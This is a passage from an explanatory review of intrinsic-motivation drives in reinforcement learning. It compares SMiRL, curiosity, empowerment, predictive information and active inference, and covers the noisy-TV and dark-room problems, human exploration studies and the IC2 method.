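*Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues, 2021) applies the method to a simulated office. Each day, a controller receives the electricity grid's prices and sets its own hourly prices for the office workers, who shift their energy use to save money. The controller's task is to reduce the building's electricity bill. Its SMiRL reward is higher when consumption at each hour is close to that hour's usual level. The workers are fairly predictable, so much of the instability comes from the controller trying different prices.

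With SMiRL added, the controller reached its best performance after about 50,000 steps, compared with 110,000 without it. Both versions ended up with the same task reward, but energy use was steadier with SMiRL. The best weight for SMiRL was about 0.12, while 0.01 made no real difference. At 0.25 and above, the controller did worse than without SMiRL and settled on poorer prices, possibly because it explored too little.

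The evidence is encouraging but limited. Arnold and colleagues tuned the weight in the same simulation. Their error bands show variation within blocks of 100 steps rather than between runs, so it is unclear how repeatable the speed-up is. Each step is a simulated day, so 50,000 steps take about 137 years, and a real office would need a controller that had already done nearly all its learning in simulation.

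The controller eliminated energy use during the most expensive hours, but shifted much of it to the hours just before. If many buildings did this, the new peaks would be bad for the grid. Arnold and colleagues attribute the problem to the simulation, which didn't penalise such peaks, and propose changing the task reward to spread consumption more evenly. The SMiRL reward couldn't have corrected the problem, because a surge at the same time every day is just as familiar as steady use.

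## Which of these drives ignore noise, and what does each reward instead?

In principle, none of the three alternatives attracts an agent to pure noise as prediction-error curiosity does, but they avoid the problem in different ways and lead the agent to different places. They are easiest to compare if every agent is put in the same small building.

### Four rooms

Suppose an agent carries a pad with eight buttons and can stay in any of four rooms. Each room has a screen that shows one picture per step:

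- In the dark room, the screen always shows the same black picture.
- In the static room, it shows one of eight pictures at random.
- In the panel room, each button brings up its own picture.
- In the clock room, eight pictures appear in a fixed order.

The buttons do nothing outside the panel room. The agent already has a perfect model of the building, so only real randomness can surprise it. The table gives the number of bits per step for an agent that stays in one room.

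| Quantity | Dark | Static | Panel | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error (curiosity raises it) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One-step empowerment | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Predictive information | 0 | 0 | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Entropy of the pictures seen (SMiRL lowers it) | 0 | 3 | 0 to 3 | 3 |

The agent with prediction-error curiosity goes to the static room and stays there. A repaired form of curiosity that rewards learning progress would give it no reward in any room, because the agent's model can't improve.

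The agent that maximises empowerment goes to the panel. The clock shows just as many pictures, but in the same order whatever the agent does. The panel provides 3 bits of empowerment even if the agent never presses a button, because empowerment measures what the agent could do there.

Predictive information depends on what the agent does. If the agent presses the panel's buttons at random, no picture helps predict the next, so the score is zero. The score is also zero if the agent keeps pressing the same button, because the picture never changes. Pressing the buttons in a fixed order gives 3 bits, the same as watching the clock, so this agent has no reason to prefer controlling the pictures to watching them.

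The SMiRL agent goes to the dark room, or goes to the panel and presses the same button repeatedly, because either keeps the entropy at zero. An agent that instead minimised the error of its next-step model could also stay at the clock, where the next picture is always predictable.

### Why noise cancels out

Empowerment and predictive information are both based on mutual information:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

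Y is what the agent observes later. For empowerment, X is the agent's action, and for predictive information, X is what the agent observed earlier. If Y is independent of X, the two terms are equal and cancel, so the static room scores zero for both drives.

Noise also cancels when it appears next to something worthwhile. Suppose the agent observes both a signal Y and some noise N, which is independent of X and Y together. The entropies of independent things add up, so

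I(X;Y,N) = [H(Y) + H(N)] − [H(Y|X) + H(N)] = I(X;Y)

For example, if someone puts the random television beside the panel, the entropy of the agent's view rises to 6 bits. Once we know which button the agent pressed, 3 bits of uncertainty remain, so the difference is still 3 bits. The television adds equally to both entropies however the agent chooses its buttons, so it doesn't change the maximum difference, which is the empowerment. Noise that garbles the signal, such as a panel that sometimes turns on the wrong light, can lower empowerment but never raise it.

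Prediction-error curiosity rewards H(Y|X), the term that the other two drives subtract. The television therefore adds 3 bits to its reward at every step.

SMiRL doesn't subtract anything, so the television adds 3 bits to its penalty at every step. A SMiRL agent therefore avoids noise rather than ignoring it. When the television is beside the panel, an agent that maximises empowerment stays at the panel, but a SMiRL agent leaves for the dark room, even though it could keep the panel's picture still.

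### Switches, slow televisions and copied cards

Cancellation removes only noise that is unrelated to X, and some meaningless things don't meet this condition.

Suppose the static room has a remote control that turns the screen on or off. The agent can't choose the picture, but it can choose whether one appears, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment. If it turns the screen on half the time, the entropy of what it sees is 2.5 bits, and 1.5 bits remain once the action is known. The empowerment would still be 1 bit if the screen showed one of a thousand pictures at random, or always showed the same one, because empowerment here depends only on the agent's control of the switch.

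The remote control that Burda and colleagues gave their agents changed the channel at random. An agent that could either switch to one of eight equally likely pictures or keep the current one would have an empowerment of 0.72 bits, which is less than 1 bit because the new picture is sometimes the same as the old one. An agent with nothing else to control might therefore still go to the television, but would leave for the panel if it could.

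A slowly changing television is a bigger problem for predictive information. Suppose that at each step the screen keeps its picture with 90% probability and otherwise switches to one of the other seven at random. The current picture is then a good guide to the next, and the predictive information is 2.25 bits, although the pictures are as meaningless as before. Drifting clouds would have a similar effect. The agent's empowerment is still zero, because it can't affect the screen or the clouds.

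Belikov describes how randomness can count towards empowerment through the agent's own behaviour. In the example, a dealer draws cards at random and stacks them on a table, while a robot waves left whenever it sees a red card and right whenever it sees a black one. Anyone can work out every wave from the finished stack, so after ten cards there are 10 bits of mutual information between the actions and the final state, even though the robot had no effect on the cards.

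The original open-loop definition avoids this problem because the agent has to fix its actions before it sees any cards. For an agent that reacts, one solution is to compare each action with its probability given everything the agent had seen by then. The robot's waves were certain once it saw the cards, so it earns nothing for copying them. Under this version, however, an agent with a notebook can earn the maximum by writing random symbols in it, which is real but not very useful control. Learned skills also avoid the card problem, because the program draws the skill code before the cards appear, and copying the cards reveals nothing about the code.

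### Noise that comes back through estimation

The argument above assumes that the agent knows the true probabilities. A learning agent has to estimate them, and a small sample of noise usually contains patterns by chance.

Suppose an agent in the static room tries its eight buttons at random, 100 times in all, and counts which picture follows each one. There are 64 combinations of button and picture, so each comes up only once or twice on average. Some never occur and others occur four or five times. A simple estimate treats these accidents as real effects of the buttons. A standard approximation for the average error, in bits, is

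(number of actions − 1) × (number of outcomes − 1) ÷ (2 × samples × ln 2)

Here that is 49 ÷ 138.6, or about 0.35 bits, although the true value is zero. The approximation is slightly low with so few samples, and the exact average is about 0.42 bits. Maximising over the action probabilities makes the error worse, because it favours the buttons whose results happened to look most distinctive.

With 1,000 samples, the error drops to about 0.035 bits, so the agent doesn't stay in the static room forever, whereas with prediction-error curiosity it would. But the number of samples needed grows with the number of action sequences, and there are 32,768 sequences of five presses. If the agent tries 100 of them once each, each sequence appears to always produce the same outcome. The estimate is then nearly 3 bits, so the static looks almost as controllable as the panel.

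Neural networks can make a different mistake. One popular kind of estimator learns to tell real combinations of state, action and next state from false ones. If the program makes the false ones by shuffling next states from many different situations, Belikov points out, the network no longer estimates empowerment. It estimates

I(S,A;S′) = I(S;S′) + I(A;S′|S)

The first part is how much the current state reveals about the next one without the action, and the second is the agent's control. In the clock room, the first part is 3 bits and the second is zero, so an agent trained on this estimate would treat watching the clock as controlling it. The estimate would measure control only if the false next states could have followed from the same state.

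### Noisy places worth visiting

Ignoring noise can be a drawback, because useful places can be noisy. For example, Garg and colleagues' empowerment estimate dropped at the random teleporters, which might still be the fastest way across the maze.

Suppose an agent has to spend five steps in the static room to get from the dark room to the panel. One-step empowerment is zero in both rooms, so it gives the agent no reason to start crossing. A horizon long enough to reach the panel would fix this. A SMiRL agent would incur an average of at least 3 bits of surprisal per step, or 15 bits for the crossing, so it should cross only if it expects to reduce its later surprisal by more than that.

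Empowerment is also low when an agent has only weak control over something important. If a treatment raises a patient's chance of recovery from 50% to 60%, the choice between giving and withholding it provides only about 0.007 bits of empowerment, compared with 1 bit for a working light switch. Empowerment is measured as channel capacity, which depends on how reliably the agent can produce different outcomes, not on how much those outcomes matter.

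Forms of curiosity that have been modified to handle noise are better suited to unexplored places, because they reward the agent for finding out whether something that looks like noise really is noise or just something it hasn't learned yet.

### One framework for all of them

The drives are similar enough to fit into one mathematical framework. Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018), in *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, started from active inference, which normally treats learning and choosing actions as a single calculation, and took it apart. Their agent works in three stages:

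1. It updates its beliefs. For every sequence of actions it might take, these give the probabilities of future observations, future states of the world and the unknown parameters of its own model.
2. A motivation function turns those probabilities into one number for each sequence.
3. The agent takes the first action of the sequence with the highest number, or chooses at random in a way that favours high numbers.

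Any of the drives can serve as the motivation function in the second stage, including empowerment, predictive information and expected free energy (the usual choice in active inference). A researcher can therefore swap one drive for another and leave the rest of the agent alone, which should make comparisons fairer. A drive for knowledge, which rewards mutual information between future observations and the model's parameters, can also fill this role. It gives zero reward in all four rooms because the agent already knows the parameters.

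*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* claims that several of these drives are all ways of keeping entropy high subject to a constraint. For empowerment, the constraint is that the agent must be able to control the outcomes. Predictive information, which the paper doesn't discuss, fits the same description if the constraint is that the outcomes must be predictable.

The paper compares empowerment with two other drives. One is expected free energy, which it writes as risk plus ambiguity. Risk is the divergence between the observations a plan is expected to produce and the preferred ones. Ambiguity is the uncertainty about what the agent will observe even if it knows the state of the world. The other is the maximum occupancy principle, which rewards an agent for varied behaviour and varied consequences. Its reward per step is

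α × H(A|s) + β × H(S′|s,A)

where α and β are weights set by the designer.

The results in the four rooms depend heavily on how each agent is set up. In the table, the agent that minimises expected free energy prefers all eight pictures equally, including black. The occupancy agent has α = 1 and presses its buttons at random, so it gets 3 bits for varied actions in every room.

| Score in bits per step | Dark | Static | Panel | Clock |
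|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected free energy, with each picture a state of the world (lower is better) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Expected free energy, with the static a fault in the camera (lower is better) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Maximum occupancy, β = 1 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Maximum occupancy, β = −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

An agent that minimises expected free energy can be drawn to static if it prefers all observations equally. Random pictures match those even preferences, and each one tells the agent something new about the present state of the world. If the designer instead models the static as a single state seen through a faulty camera, the agent is no longer drawn to it, even though it sees the same pictures.

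The constrained-entropy paper cites an earlier result that empowerment is a special case of active inference when every plan is equally risky. Having no favourite picture isn't enough to meet that condition here, because the static has a risk of zero and the other rooms have a risk of 3 bits.

Maximum occupancy with a positive β rewards noise directly. The paper mentions that a negative β approximates empowerment, since it penalises unpredictable consequences. This keeps the agent out of the static, but the dark room scores as much as the panel because the agent gets credit for pressing buttons that do nothing. True empowerment also requires that the outcome show which button the agent pressed.

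The paper argues that entropy alone is not enough either. In experiments, agents that maximise occupancy avoid death because the simulations treat it as a state where nothing varies. In reality, a dead body decays and becomes more disordered, so pure entropy maximisation should make death attractive. The paper concludes that these agents rely on a hidden constraint, a fixed boundary between the agent and the rest of the world.

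The common framework is useful for seeing which term each drive includes or leaves out, but it doesn't make the drives equivalent, because agents following different versions of the formula end up in different situations.

### What people and children seek

Psychologists have started to compare these quantities with human exploration. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) has the largest dataset, covering 29,493 players of *Little Alchemy 2*. Players start with four elements and can combine them to make up to 720 objects. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as adults trying to make elements that increased the number of available reactions. This resembles empowerment, which can be measured by counting options in a world without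 noise. However, the same two elements always produce the same result, so the game can't show whether people ignore noise.

Lidayan and colleagues used Crafter, the survival game in which Ji and colleagues tested SEE. They let 26 children aged 8 to 12 and 24 adults play for up to 20 minutes without a goal or a score. The children took more than 1,300 actions each on average, and the adults more than 2,700. For comparison, they trained three groups of 13 agents for a million steps, with a reward based on entropy, information gain or the game's achievements. They did not train any agents to maximise empowerment because calculating it required too much computation.

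The adults explored further than the agents with intrinsic rewards on every measure. The children did about as well as the information-gain agents but covered more of the map. Adults who unlocked more achievements also had higher entropy, information gain and empowerment. In children, only entropy and empowerment correlated with overall achievements. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan et al., 2025), an earlier paper on the same study, found no significant link with information gain in adults either, so that link is less settled.

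The agents trained to raise entropy ended up with less of it than the other trained agents, which looks like a mild case of the noisy-TV problem. Lidayan and colleagues measured entropy over a simplified description of the game, which covered the inventory, the object in front of the player and any gain in health or food. The agents had to estimate it from the full view, which also includes meaningless differences such as the exact positions of trees. They may have spent their time seeking those differences.

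Lidayan and colleagues showed that good explorers gain a lot of control, but not that they explore in order to gain it. They estimated empowerment, the measure of control, from each player's own record and added it up over every state, counting untried states as zero. A player who gathers more kinds of items visits more states, so the total tends to rise with progress whatever the player is trying to do. An action that a player has tried only once also looks perfectly reliable, as in the example with too few samples.

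Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, which happens to resemble the four rooms. They showed 80 children aged 5 to 10 and 120 adults three machines that turned a star into another star. Each machine had three slots of different sizes. The first machine always produced the same star, like the dark room. The second produced a star that matched the size of the slot, like the panel, and the third produced a star of random size, like the static. Yiu and colleagues call the first machine "purely controllable", but its empowerment is zero because the choice of slot makes no difference. The random machine's empowerment is also zero, while the matching machine's is 1.58 bits.

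Yiu and colleagues then asked which machine people would keep for work, meaning making new things, and which they would keep for play. For work, 75% of adults and 49% of children chose the matching machine, where guessing would give 33%. The random machine was chosen by 20% of children. The paper gives 66.7% for adults, which can't be right if 75% chose the matching machine, and the test statistic fits 6.7%. For play, 59% of adults and 31% of children chose the matching machine, and the children's choices were spread about evenly over the three machines. Both groups chose the random machine significantly more often for play than for work.

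A second experiment, with 66 children and 60 adults, used two machines that each combined control with noise. In one, the slot determined the star's size while its brightness varied at random. In the other, the slot determined brightness while size varied at random. When asked which machine they would keep to make things bigger, 73% of children and 80% of adults chose the one that controlled size. To make things brighter, 71% of children and 88% of adults chose the one that controlled brightness. People as young as five can often identify the feature they control and ignore the one that varies at random.

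But these questions gave people a goal, and anyone with a goal has a reason to want control. Studies of infants come closer to testing whether people want control for its own sake. Yiu and colleagues describe experiments from the 1970s in which three-month-olds learned to kick to move a mobile tied to one foot. In related work, infants smiled and cooed when their own actions reliably produced an effect, but not when the same effect happened regardless of what they did. This fits empowerment better than it fits a preference for varied or predictable sights. In Yiu and colleagues' own experiments, the question about play comes closest to testing an intrinsic drive, and children showed no clear preference for control on that question.

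## Why would a surprise-minimising agent leave a dark room?

In the building with four rooms, the SMiRL agent could do no better than sit in the dark. Critics raise the dark-room objection, that any agent that minimises surprise should look for a place where nothing changes and stay there. They first raised it against a theory of the brain, and most of the people who argue about it are neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers.

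### The free energy principle

The theory is the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston has developed since the 2000s. It starts from the fact that a living thing can survive only in a small range of states. A fish has to stay in water, and a person's temperature has to stay close to 37 degrees. Being on dry land is a very improbable state for a fish, so an animal that keeps its surprisal low also tends to stay alive.

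An animal can't calculate surprisal exactly, because it would have to consider every hidden cause that might have produced what it senses. According to Friston, it lowers a related quantity, variational free energy. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, set out the mathematics, which amounts to

F = −log p(o) + D

Here −log p(o) is the surprisal of the observation o under the animal's model. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between what the animal believes about the hidden causes and what it would believe after interpreting the observation perfectly. D is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprisal. The animal can lower free energy by perceiving, which improves its beliefs and reduces D, or by acting, which changes what it observes. Active inference, the theory behind expected free energy, builds on this principle.

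The objection is that if everything an animal does serves to keep its surprisal low, and nothing surprising happens in a dark, silent room, then it should enter one and never leave. Animals don't do this, and one that did would starve. *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, a 2009 paper on the principle, reports that friends and colleagues "invariably respond" by asking whether they should head for a dark room.

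Sims (2017), in *The Problems with Prediction*, divides the objection into three problems. The negative problem is to explain why minimising surprise doesn't just mean minimising stimulation. The positive problem is to explain why an animal that has left the room would play, explore or take advantage of a windfall. The triviality problem is whether the theory rules out any behaviour. Sims shows how answering one problem tends to raise another.

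### Darkness can be surprising

In *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012), written as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist and a philosopher, Friston answers that surprisal always depends on a model. An animal's sensations in a dark room have low entropy, but their average surprisal under the animal's own model may be high. If the model gives darkness a probability of 1/64, every dark moment has 6 bits of surprisal, even though the room never changes. This animal would be less surprised somewhere with light. Some animals have evolved to live in caves, so their models predict darkness, and they stay there.

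Thornton, the information theorist, thinks surprise minimisation leads to a dilemma. If the model's probabilities are the frequencies of past sensations, the agent should shut out its senses or find a dark room. If the probabilities can be anything, any behaviour minimises surprise under some model.

Thornton imagines four surprise-minimising camera robots at a football match, each of which sees a patch of pink. One expects to see solid objects, and crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view. Another finds patches of colour normal and does nothing. A third finds untextured colour improbable, so it wanders until it finds a tartan flag to look at. The fourth understands football, realises that there is a pink elephant on the pitch, and flees.

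Friston accepts that the principle contains a tautology and says this is deliberate. He compares it to natural selection, where the survivors are by definition the fit ones. He says evolution, or a robot's designer, would select the model with the lowest average free energy in a given environment. Clark, the philosopher, doubts that this picks out a single best model, because many different animals live successfully in the same wood. He agrees that people have no reason to stay in the dark room, but says the theory then has to explain how we became creatures that expect something other than a dark room.

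Learning makes the dilemma worse. Suppose the animal has made 64 observations, one of them in the dark, so its model gives darkness a probability of 1/64. After another 64 observations in the dark, the probability is 65/128 and the surprisal is just under 1 bit. After 640 instead of 64, the surprisal is about 0.14 bits. By then the animal is used to the dark and has little reason to leave. SMiRL updates its model in much the same way, so Friston's answer doesn't help a SMiRL agent.

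A surprise-minimising agent that expects light will leave a dark room only if it keeps expecting light while the room stays dark. But an expectation that the agent keeps despite contrary evidence, and acts to make true, is very hard to distinguish from a goal.

Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, studied the problem with a simulated agent and traced it to the long-standing belief that agents should have accurate models of the world. A thermostat shows why accuracy may be the wrong requirement. We could describe a thermostat set to 20 degrees as expecting 20 degrees. If it instead learned from a cold house to expect 15, its model would be accurate, but it would never turn on the heating.

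### Do the expectations explain anything?

Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, argue that expectations of this kind explain too much. They are criticising predictive processing, a family of theories in which the mind's core aim is to minimise errors in predicting its own experience. If people leave dark rooms because they predict that they will leave, we can also say that people dance because they predict they won't stay still. Sun and Firestone compare this to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. The linguist Noam Chomsky replied that if any activity can reinforce itself, calling it reinforcing explains nothing.

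They also ask why a thirsty person drinks. Someone who predicts that they will drink, but notices that they aren't, has a prediction error. Drinking would remove the error, but so would dropping the prediction, which might be easier. The theory could treat the prediction as fixed, but people do seem to revise it when they are fasting or when the water is unsafe.

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, reply that the brain holds each prediction with some degree of confidence, which they call precision. Some predictions, such as having enough glucose in the blood, have high precision from birth, so the animal acts to make them true instead of giving them up. In a hunger striker, a social expectation temporarily has higher precision than the signals from the body. Van de Cruys and colleagues also point out that explanations based on desires can be just as circular,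 as when we say that people give to charity because they want to be charitable. They say the theory makes testable predictions once we specify an animal's body, environment and initial expectations.

That makes the theory more coherent, but the initial expectations still determine whether the animal stays in the dark. Sun and Firestone respond to this and another reply in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, arguing that these "optimistic" predictions reintroduce desires under another name. A feast with friends is an optimistic prediction for someone who wants company, but not for an ascetic who prefers to meditate alone.

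They also point out that people often try to prevent what they predict. Someone who expects to drink too much on a night out may ask friends to stop them, even though drinking too much would remove the prediction error. A defender could reply that this prediction has low precision. But if precision is high for the outcomes people want and low for the ones they fear, it plays the same role in the explanation that desire did.

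I think the critics are right that minimising surprise is not enough to explain why an animal leaves. This doesn't show that the free energy principle is false, and a theory that has to be filled in separately for each animal can still be useful.

### Wouldn't hunger force it out?

An animal that stays in a dark room eventually becomes hungry and thirsty, and a healthy animal doesn't expect to be in those states for long. Defenders of surprise minimisation therefore say that a dark room keeps surprise low only for a short time. Sims describes a version in which the brain predicts signals from inside the body, such as glucose levels and temperature, as well as sights and sounds, whereas the dark-room objection is based only on the external senses.

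Sun and Firestone reply that hunger is highly predictable. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who says his brain could easily predict that in a dark room he would get hungrier and hungrier and then die. An agent could predict its hunger without being motivated by it.

The disagreement comes from two of the meanings of surprise described earlier. An agent with a good next-step model predicts that it will be slightly hungrier in an hour, so starving produces almost no surprisal. But if surprise is measured against built-in preferences that give hunger a low probability, hunger is surprising however predictable it was. The reply works only with the second meaning, so the preferences again explain why the agent leaves.

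Sun and Firestone then add an intravenous drip with the right balance of nutrients, a thermostat and whatever else the body needs. In this "Homeostatic Room", the body's signals stay where they should be, so hunger no longer gives anyone a reason to leave. Most people would presumably still want to get out. To explain that, a defender of surprise minimisation has to add expectations about friends, walks and everything else people like.

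### Wouldn't curiosity draw it out?

Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, give a different reply. An agent that wants to keep its prediction errors low over a long time needs to know how the world works, so it should accept some surprise now in order to avoid more later. To plan ahead, they say, it minimises expected free energy. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) gives its two parts, which we can write as

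G = average of [−log p(o | C)] − expected information gain

The first part is the average surprisal of future observations under the agent's preferences, C. The second is how much those observations are expected to change the agent's beliefs about the state of the world. The agent favours plans with low G, so it looks for observations that it prefers or can learn from.

Suppose an agent can observe five things: darkness and four different pictures. It is in a dark room next to a lit room, where one of the pictures hangs permanently on the wall. The agent doesn't know which picture it is.

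If the agent has flat preferences, it gives each of the five possible observations a preferred probability of 1/5, so each has a surprise of log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, under those preferences. The agent learns nothing in the dark room, so the total there is 2.32 bits. In the lit room, it gains 2 bits of information by finding out which picture is there, and subtracting these from the surprise leaves 0.32 bits. The agent goes to the lit room because the total is lower. Once it knows the picture, it has nothing left to learn, and the lit room's total is also 2.32 bits.

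The table shows how the costs change with the preferred probability of darkness. The four pictures share the rest equally.

| Preferred probability of darkness | Dark room (bits) | Lit room, picture unknown (bits) | Lit room, picture known (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.32 | 0.15 | 2.15 |
| 0.2 (flat) | 2.32 | 0.32 | 2.32 |
| 0.3 | 1.74 | 0.51 | 2.51 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 3.32 | 5.32 |

In this example, the agent goes to see the picture whenever its preferred probability of darkness is below one half, but it stays in the lit room afterwards only if that probability is below one fifth. Curiosity draws it out only for a while, and where it ends up depends on its preferences. At 0.9, it never leaves the dark room. At 0.3, it goes to see the picture and then returns to the dark. At 0.1, it goes to the lit room and stays there.

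If the lit room instead shows a new random picture at every step, the quantity the agent minimises depends on its model, as it did in the static room. With flat preferences, that quantity is 2.32 bits if the agent models the pictures as noise, but 0.32 bits at every step if it models each picture as a new state of the world.

Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, had offered an earlier version of this reply. They score a plan by how closely its likely outcomes match the preferred ones:

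value = entropy of the outcomes + expected log of their preferred probabilities

When an agent has no strong preference, the entropy term makes it visit many different states. With flat preferences, staying in the dark room and looking at a known picture are each worth −2.32 bits. But if each picture counts as an outcome, the room with random pictures is worth −0.32 bits at every step, so the agent can leave the dark room and then stay in the room with random pictures.

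Friston has said that the first thing we would do on entering a dark room is turn on the lights, because that resolves uncertainty. Lundh (2026) quotes this remark in a review of the textbook *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, in reply to the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who recently restated the dark-room objection and concluded that perception and action can't be only about reducing surprise. The remark fits the example, where turning on the lights lowers the cost from 2.32 bits to 0.32, but it doesn't explain why anyone would leave the lights on after seeing the room. Lundh also argues that human models include a preference for light, which would explain it.

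The 2018 paper *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* shows how easily an explanation based on preferences can be confused with one based on the value of knowledge. It credits expected free energy with solving the dark-room problem elegantly, but the reason it gives is that humans, unlike bats, don't expect to spend long in the dark. That expectation is a preference, and it would make an agent leave the room even if the agent placed no value on knowledge.

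Sun and Firestone object that Seth and colleagues don't say how far ahead people look. It could be a day or a lifetime, and a flexible horizon can fit almost any behaviour. People also replay songs they know by heart, and a dying patient may take one last exciting trip, though neither activity can do much to improve their future predictions. Seth and colleagues admit that their approach may not explain poetry or rollercoasters in detail. They defend the principle as a framework for producing testable models, such as models of how people move their eyes to gather information.

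Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, adds that survival often depends on acting quickly. Reaching the right answer eventually doesn't help an animal if a lion is approaching now.

### Does curiosity follow from minimising surprise?

Seth and colleagues say that the value an agent places on knowledge follows from the mathematics and doesn't have to be added. If it did have to be added, the agent would leave the dark room because of a second drive, and surprise minimisation wouldn't explain why it left.

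Millidge and colleagues looked for the origin of this term. Variational free energy, the quantity for the present moment, can also be split into two parts. One penalises beliefs that explain the observation badly. The other, called complexity, penalises beliefs for moving away from what the agent believed before. If we extend the same formula to the future in the most direct way, the complexity part penalises plans that would change the agent's beliefs, and those are the informative ones. Millidge and colleagues call the result the free energy of the future and show how it relates to the usual score:

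expected free energy = free energy of the future − expected information gain

In the example with flat preferences, the unknown picture has an expected free energy of 0.32 bits. Its free energy of the future is 2 bits higher, at 2.32 bits, the same as for the dark room. An agent that minimised the free energy of the future would have no reason to go and look at the picture.

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley also co-wrote *Curious Inferences*, so they have in effect supplied both the reply and the best objection to it. The two papers are compatible if we read them carefully, because curiosity does follow from expected free energy, but expected free energy doesn't follow from minimising free energy in the future. *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* (2021) describes expected free energy as "explicitly constructed to elicit information-seeking behavior". *Applications of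 the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) argues that a proper free energy of the future should bound future surprisal, as ordinary free energy bounds present surprisal, and that expected free energy doesn't do this.

Millidge and colleagues propose another justification for valuing knowledge. Their agent minimises the divergence between the future it predicts and the future it desires, which they show also makes it seek information. This seems a reasonable principle for designing an agent, but it assumes a desired future, so it can't show that a drive to avoid surprise is enough by itself to make an agent leave a dark room.

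### What this means for a machine

The triviality problem is serious for a theory meant to explain every mind. It matters much less to an engineer, who has to choose the agent's expectations anyway and can choose ones that make it leave the room. Sims considers a similar solution for brains, in which some processes seek rewards directly and surprise minimisation explains only part of what the brain does. This would solve all three problems, but it would mean giving up the idea that one principle explains everything. A designer who adds a task reward to SMiRL has already stopped relying on a single principle.

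Constant, Friston and Clark (2024) come close to conceding the point in *Cultivating creativity*, which says that a predictive agent can escape a dark room only if it believes it should. Such an agent can leave the room but can't easily look for anything outside its existing model, a difficulty they call the "Enlightened Room Problem".

The design of their simulation illustrates the first point. An agent starts in the middle of a grid of 100 by 100 cells and has to reach the edge, collecting some of the 250 rewards on the way. It has information only about its own cell and the eight around it, and plans one step ahead. Constant and colleagues gave it a strong aversion to its current cell specifically so that it wouldn't stay there. This is a sensible way to get an agent moving, but it means the agent moves because of a preference its designers built in.

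Two groups of engineers have looked for a more general way to make an agent leave the dark room without specifying what it should find outside.

### Minimising uncertainty about the whole environment

An agent in a dark room has very predictable observations, but it may know nothing about what is happening in the next room. *Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses this difference by training an agent to keep its beliefs about the whole environment stable, including the parts it can't see. Berseth, who led the work on SMiRL, also worked on this paper.

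Their simplest test has an empty room and a busy room. Two particles move around the busy room until the agent "tags" them, which stops them for good. The agent sees only a small area around itself. Rhinehart and colleagues compared three rewards:

- An agent that applied SMiRL to its observations often hid in the empty room and left the particles moving.
- An agent with a reward for information about the present state of the world found the particles and watched them, but didn't stop them.
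- An agent with the new reward found the particles and stopped them.

A simplified version shows why. In it, each particle jumps at random to one of eight positions at every step, and the agent can watch only one at a time. The table leaves out the agent's own position and the time it takes to catch the particles.

| What the agent does | Entropy of what it sees (bits) | Information gained per step (bits) | Entropy of its average belief (bits) |
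|---|---|---|---|
| Hides in the empty room | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Watches one particle | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Stops both particles | 0 | 0 | 0 |

SMiRL lowers the first quantity, and the agent can do this as well by hiding as by stopping the particles, though hiding is much easier. The information reward raises the second, so the agent keeps watching, like the agent in the first section that earned a reward for every throw of a die. The new reward lowers the third. The average belief is what the agent believed about the particles at each step, averaged over the episode. It is spread out if the agent doesn't know where a particle is, or knows but the particle keeps moving. The agent can therefore lower the third quantity only by stopping the particles.

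The method, called Intrinsic Control via Information Capture (IC2), has four parts:

1. A neural network learns from camera images to maintain beliefs about the environment, including objects that are out of view.
2. The program averages these beliefs over the current episode.
3. A control policy receives a reward for keeping the average concentrated on a few states.
4. A separate exploration policy goes wherever several versions of the model disagree, and collects data there to train the network.

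The exploration policy is necessary because an agent that has never encountered the particles doesn't know that it is uncertain about them. It could stay in the empty room with stable beliefs about only that room. So this solution to the dark-room problem also relies on curiosity, in the repaired form that rewards disagreement between models.

Unlike SMiRL's reward, this one doesn't drive the agent away from noise. If the agent knows about a random television that it can't turn off, the television adds 3 bits to the entropy of the agent's average belief whether or not the agent is watching. Leaving the room doesn't lower that entropy, so the television has no effect on where the agent should go.

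Rhinehart and colleagues report that their agents also learned to find and control moving objects in several 3D environments, with no outside reward. The approach suits worlds in which the agent can stop things from moving. It also treats all change, even predictable change, as something to prevent. In one illustration, the agent builds a fence around a goat so that it always knows where the goat is.

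### Learning whether to seek or avoid surprise

Hugessen and colleagues let the agent learn whether to minimise or maximise surprise, because either objective alone can leave it with little to do. A calm world, such as their static maze, has little surprise to reduce, and an agent can add little surprise to a world that is already chaotic.

One approach treats the choice between minimising and maximising surprise as a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a player faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and must try each often enough to find the best without wasting too many turns on the others. Here, one machine gives the agent the SMiRL reward, log p(s), and the other gives the same reward with its sign reversed. The payout depends on how much control the agent gains over the entropy of its environment, whether by raising or lowering it. In a calm world, raising entropy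 should make more difference, so the agent should learn to seek surprise and leave the dark room. In a chaotic world, it should learn to reduce entropy.

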